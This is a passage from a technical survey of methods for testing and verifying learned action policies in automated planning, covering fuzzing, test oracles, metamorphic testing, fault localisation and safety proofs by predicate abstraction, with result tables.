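The definition covers the whole run from s, so the policy's first action may be good even when the run fails. Searching for individually bad actions would miss some failures, such as the loop in the second section, where every action begins a valid plan but the run never ends.

To confirm a bug, a tester has to know that a plan exists where the policy fails, or that a lower-cost plan exists than the one the policy produces. In general, establishing this requires solving the planning problem, and people mostly want policies for instances where planning is too slow. Testers therefore use procedures, which software engineers call test oracles, that confirm some bugs and leave other states undecided.

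### Generating states to test

Fuzzing means running a program on random variations of an input. The fuzzer of Steinmetz and colleagues builds a pool of test states for each instance:

1. Put the initial state in the pool.
2. Pick a random state from the pool and take up to five random steps from it, avoiding any state that a quick check shows to be a dead end.
3. Add the resulting state to the pool, and repeat until the pool has 200 states or five hours have passed.

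Two options make the fuzzer more effective. The first favours steps that lead to states from which the policy needs a long plan. If the policy fails from the state a step would lead to, that state can still join the pool, but the walk takes a different step. The second option keeps a new state only if it contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that no state in the pool contains.

The researchers tested ASNet policies in ten domains, using only instances that the policy solved from the initial state, so coverage on the instances in the table is 100% by the usual measure. The table gives averages per instance with both options switched on.

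| Domain | Test states | Policy failed | Failures that were bugs | Successful plans shown to be too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% | 57% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 5% | 49% |
| Gripper | 58 | 0 | – | 90% |
| Satellite | 114 | 105 | 100% | 75% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% | 0% |
| Transport | 151 | 100 | 100% | 49% |

The fuzzer searches for states where the policy does badly, so these failure rates do not estimate coverage. In Blocksworld, 64% of the test states were solvable states where the policy failed, compared with only 8.5% when the fuzzer chose its steps uniformly at random. Even so, the policy could fail a few steps away from states it handled well.

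In Spanner, the policy failed from almost every test state, but none of these failures was a bug, because the states where it failed were unsolvable. Presumably the random steps had already taken the agent past a spanner it needed. The researchers could rule out bugs only because they had written a special program to recognise solvable states in each of the three domains with dead ends. In the other domains, the agent can undo the effects of any action, so every state is solvable and every failure is a bug.

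### Better plans as evidence

A policy has a confirmed bug if its plan costs more than an upper bound on the cost of the best plan. In practice, confirming a bug this way means finding a lower-cost plan. A lower bound, such as the value of an admissible heuristic, cannot confirm a bug.

Suppose that the robot in Gripper is in room A with two balls, and the policy carries them to room B one at a time, which takes seven actions. The heuristic from the first section gives a lower bound of 4, so the shortest plan could still have seven actions, and the bound doesn't prove that the policy has a bug. Finding a plan with five actions does prove it, because the shortest plan can then have at most five. Steinmetz and colleagues also proved that using upper and lower bounds to compare a test state with another state confirms no additional bugs, because the upper bound for the test state is enough to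 confirm any bug found this way.

Two methods were used to search for better plans than the policy's. One uses Aras, an existing program that tries to improve the policy's plan. The other tries every sequence of up to two actions and runs the policy from each resulting state. In Blocksworld, this lookahead showed that 49% of the policy's successful plans were too long, while Aras showed this for 20%. In Gripper, Aras showed it for 90% and the lookahead for 15%. Testing took hours, partly because an ASNet typically needed at least 0.2 seconds for each decision.

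### Comparing the policy with itself

A tester can sometimes confirm a bug without searching for a plan. In metamorphic testing, software engineers check whether a program's outputs for two related inputs are consistent when they don't know the correct output. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros et al., 2022) applies this idea to policies. If state t is easier than state s, and the policy succeeds from s but fails from t, then the failure from t is a bug. The success proves that s is solvable, so t must be solvable too.

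Their experiments used three simulated games instead of classical planning problems. In a driving game, for example, they made a state easier by removing a car ahead of the agent. In 24 hours of testing, the basic method confirmed an average of 71 avoidable crashes in the driving game, 59 in a moon-landing game, and 13 avoidable falls by a walking robot. An exact check, feasible only in the driving game, found 80 avoidable crashes. In the moon-landing game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would be very misleading.

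Eniser and colleagues decided by hand which changes make a state easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated this step for classical planning. Their program calculates a number D(s, t) that is never greater than h*(s) − h*(t), so t is easier than s by at least this amount. It divides the state variables into small groups, calculates a value for each group and adds the values up. State t is then a bug if

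cπ(t) > cπ(s) − D(s, t)

This follows because the policy's plan from s costs at least h*(s), so the right-hand side is at least h*(t).

For example, let s be the Gripper state with the robot and three balls in room A, and let t be the same state with one of the balls already in room B. Any plan for s becomes a plan for t if we leave out the actions that handle this ball, which include at least one pick and one drop. So D(s, t) = 2. If the policy solves s in nine actions, t has a plan with at most seven.

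| What the policy does from t | Actions | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops forever | – | Bug confirmed |
| Picks up both balls, puts one back, then carries one at a time | 9 | Bug confirmed |
| Carries the balls one at a time | 7 | Bug not detected |
| Carries both balls together | 5 | No bug |

The third case shows a weakness of the method, since a consistently inefficient policy can pass. D may also be negative. For example, if t is at most two actions harder than s, a policy that needs over two more actions from t than from s still has a bug.

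The more successful version of the method stores an upper bound for every test state. Whenever a policy run or a search improves one bound, the program uses D to improve the bounds of related states. The table shows, for five of the nine domains, the share of test states in which each method confirmed a bug.

| Domain | Test states | Optimal planner (A*) | Aras and a satisficing planner | Comparisons without search | Comparisons combined with search |
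|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 555 | 3.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Gripper | 1,966 | 83.8% | 84.1% | 32.9% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 740 | 53.0% | 54.5% | 52.7% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 1,170 | 32.6% | 32.6% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 2,797 | 34.4% | 35.3% | 27.5% | 35.4% |

A* missed some bugs because it was limited to 30 minutes per state. Comparisons were generally faster than search, so they are useful to a developer who wants some examples of bugs quickly. They add few bugs to the total in these domains, except in Satellite.

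### Finding the faulty decision

A bug state shows that the policy goes wrong later in the run, but not which decision is at fault. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) locate the faulty decision in problems where an action can have several outcomes and the aim is to avoid unsafe states. They call a decision a fault if some policy could still guarantee safety before it, but one of its possible outcomes is a state where no policy can.

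Their program finds a run that ends in an unsafe state, then works backwards through it, checking whether a safe policy exists from each state. It found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and usually exactly one. Most of these checks took a fraction of a second, because proving that an agent can stay safe is often much easier than finding an optimal plan. In classical planning, the counterpart of a fault is a step into a dead end, such as walking past a spanner the agent needs.

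A developer can use test results to improve the policy. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) brings testing into reinforcement learning for this purpose. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies in simulators, including with metamorphic tests, but users have to supply the testing method.

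### Proving that a policy avoids unsafe states

However many states a tester tries, the policy may still fail in others. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, instead try to prove that a neural policy never reaches an unsafe state. The user supplies a start condition, which describes all the possible initial states, and an unsafe condition, such as having too many blocks on the table. (In Bonet and Geffner's definition, by contrast, a safe policy is one that never enters a dead end.)

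There are usually too many reachable states to check one by one, so the method groups them:

1. Choose some predicates, which here are conditions on the state variables, such as x ≥ y. All states that give every predicate the same truth value form one abstract state.
2. Begin with the abstract states that contain a possible initial state.
3. Add a transition from one abstract state to another if the first contains at least one real state from which the policy's chosen action leads into the second.
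4. Continue until there are no new abstract states to add. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

Every real run of the policy has a matching run through the abstract states, so a proof of safety for the abstraction also holds for the real problem. The policy can still be safe when the abstraction is not, because an abstract run may join transitions that no single real run can follow.

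The third step requires a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints. In an example adapted from Vinzent and colleagues, a robot has x units of fuel and needs y units to get home, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5. The action "explore" requires x ≥ y and uses one unit of fuel. A state is unsafe if x < y. The only predicate is x ≥ y.

Without the policy, the solver looks for values with x ≥ y and x − 1 < y. It finds x = y = 1, so the abstraction has a transition to an unsafe state. To include the policy, the program adds a constraint for every neuron in the network and requires the output for "explore" to be the highest. If the network chooses "explore" only when x > y, then x − 1 is still at least y, so the solver finds no solution and the transition disappears. If no other action can lead to an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

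These queries take a lot of computation because each neuron adds two cases: it passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Vinzent and colleagues therefore use Marabou, a solver designed for such networks. Marabou treats the whole-number variables as real numbers. If there is no real-number solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If Marabou returns a fraction, such as x = 2.5, their program tries x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately.

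In the 2022 version, people had to choose the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts with no predicates, and whenever it finds an abstract run to an unsafe state, it looks for a matching real run. If no real run can follow the same sequence of actions, the program adds predicates that rule out the abstract run. If one can, but the policy would choose a different action in some state, it adds predicates that separate this state from the one that justified the abstract transition. It then rebuilds the abstraction. The researchers proved that this process always ends with either a proof of safety or a real unsafe run, although it may take too long to be practical.

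### The size and scope of the proofs

The networks in these experiments had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The table shows the results for the Transport policies and for policies that ignore the cost of moves. In the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle problems, a move can fail, so the proof has to cover every combination of failures.

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
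|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 seconds | Safe, 13 seconds | Safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 minutes | Safe, 5 minutes | Safe, 99 minutes |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 hours | No result in 12 hours | No result in 12 hours |
| 8-puzzle | Unsafe, 5 minutes | Safe, 11.1 hours | Safe, 11.7 hours |
| Transport | Unsafe, 1 second | Unsafe, 64 seconds | Unsafe, 1 second |

Of the 27 policies, the program proved 14 safe, found an unsafe run for 6, and reached no result for 7. The general-purpose verifier nuXmv proved none of them safe, though it found some of the unsafe runs faster.

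Eight blocks is far fewer than in the hard competition instances, which have at least 160. Each proof holds for every initial state that meets the start condition, but only for one number of blocks, whereas the termination proofs for rule policies cover all sizes. Vinzent and colleagues left graph neural networks, which can accept any number of objects, to future work. A later paper, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023), adapts the choice of predicates to the policy, and Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 extension to policies made of decision trees.

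The proofs also don't show that the policy reaches the goal. A policy that chooses an impossible action stops, and it counts as safe if it has not reached an unsafe state by then. A proof that a policy solves an instance would also have to show that it never stops too early and never loops.

### Simulating the policy before acting

In classical planning, nobody has to execute a policy's first action before knowing how the run will end. The model is correct and each action has one outcome, so a simulated run is identical to the real one. A cautious user can therefore proceed as follows:

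1. Run the policy in the model from the initial state and record its actions.
2. Stop if it reaches the goal, has no next step, repeats a state or exceeds a time limit.
3. If it reached the goal, check the recorded plan with a separate validator and then execute it.
4. Otherwise, discard the run and give the original problem to a search planner.

A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state will loop forever once it repeats a state. Entering a dead end in the simulation does no harm, because the planner starts from the initial state. A failure therefore only wastes time, which the break-even formula for an unreliable policy already includes.

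Validation proves that the plan works but not that it is short. A user with time to spare can try to shorten it with a program such as Aras, or search for a new, shorter plan. On very large instances, where a policy is most attractive, the fallback planner may run out of time or memory and leave the user with no plan.

This protection is missing or much weaker in several situations:

- **The model is wrong.** The simulation and the validator then share the model's mistakes, and a plan that passes both can still fail in reality.
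- **Actions have uncertain outcomes.** One successful simulation covers only one combination of outcomes, whereas a proof by predicate abstraction covers them all.
- **The agent has to act at once.** At 0.2 seconds per decision, simulating a 500-step plan takes 100 seconds.
- **The situation changes during execution.** If someone moves a block, as the baby does in Schoppers's example, the rest of the plan may no longer work. The agent can simulate the policy again from the new state, but it can no longer return to the initial state and start over, and the new state may be a dead end. Fuzzing is especially useful here, because it tests the policy in states a few unplanned steps away from its usual path.
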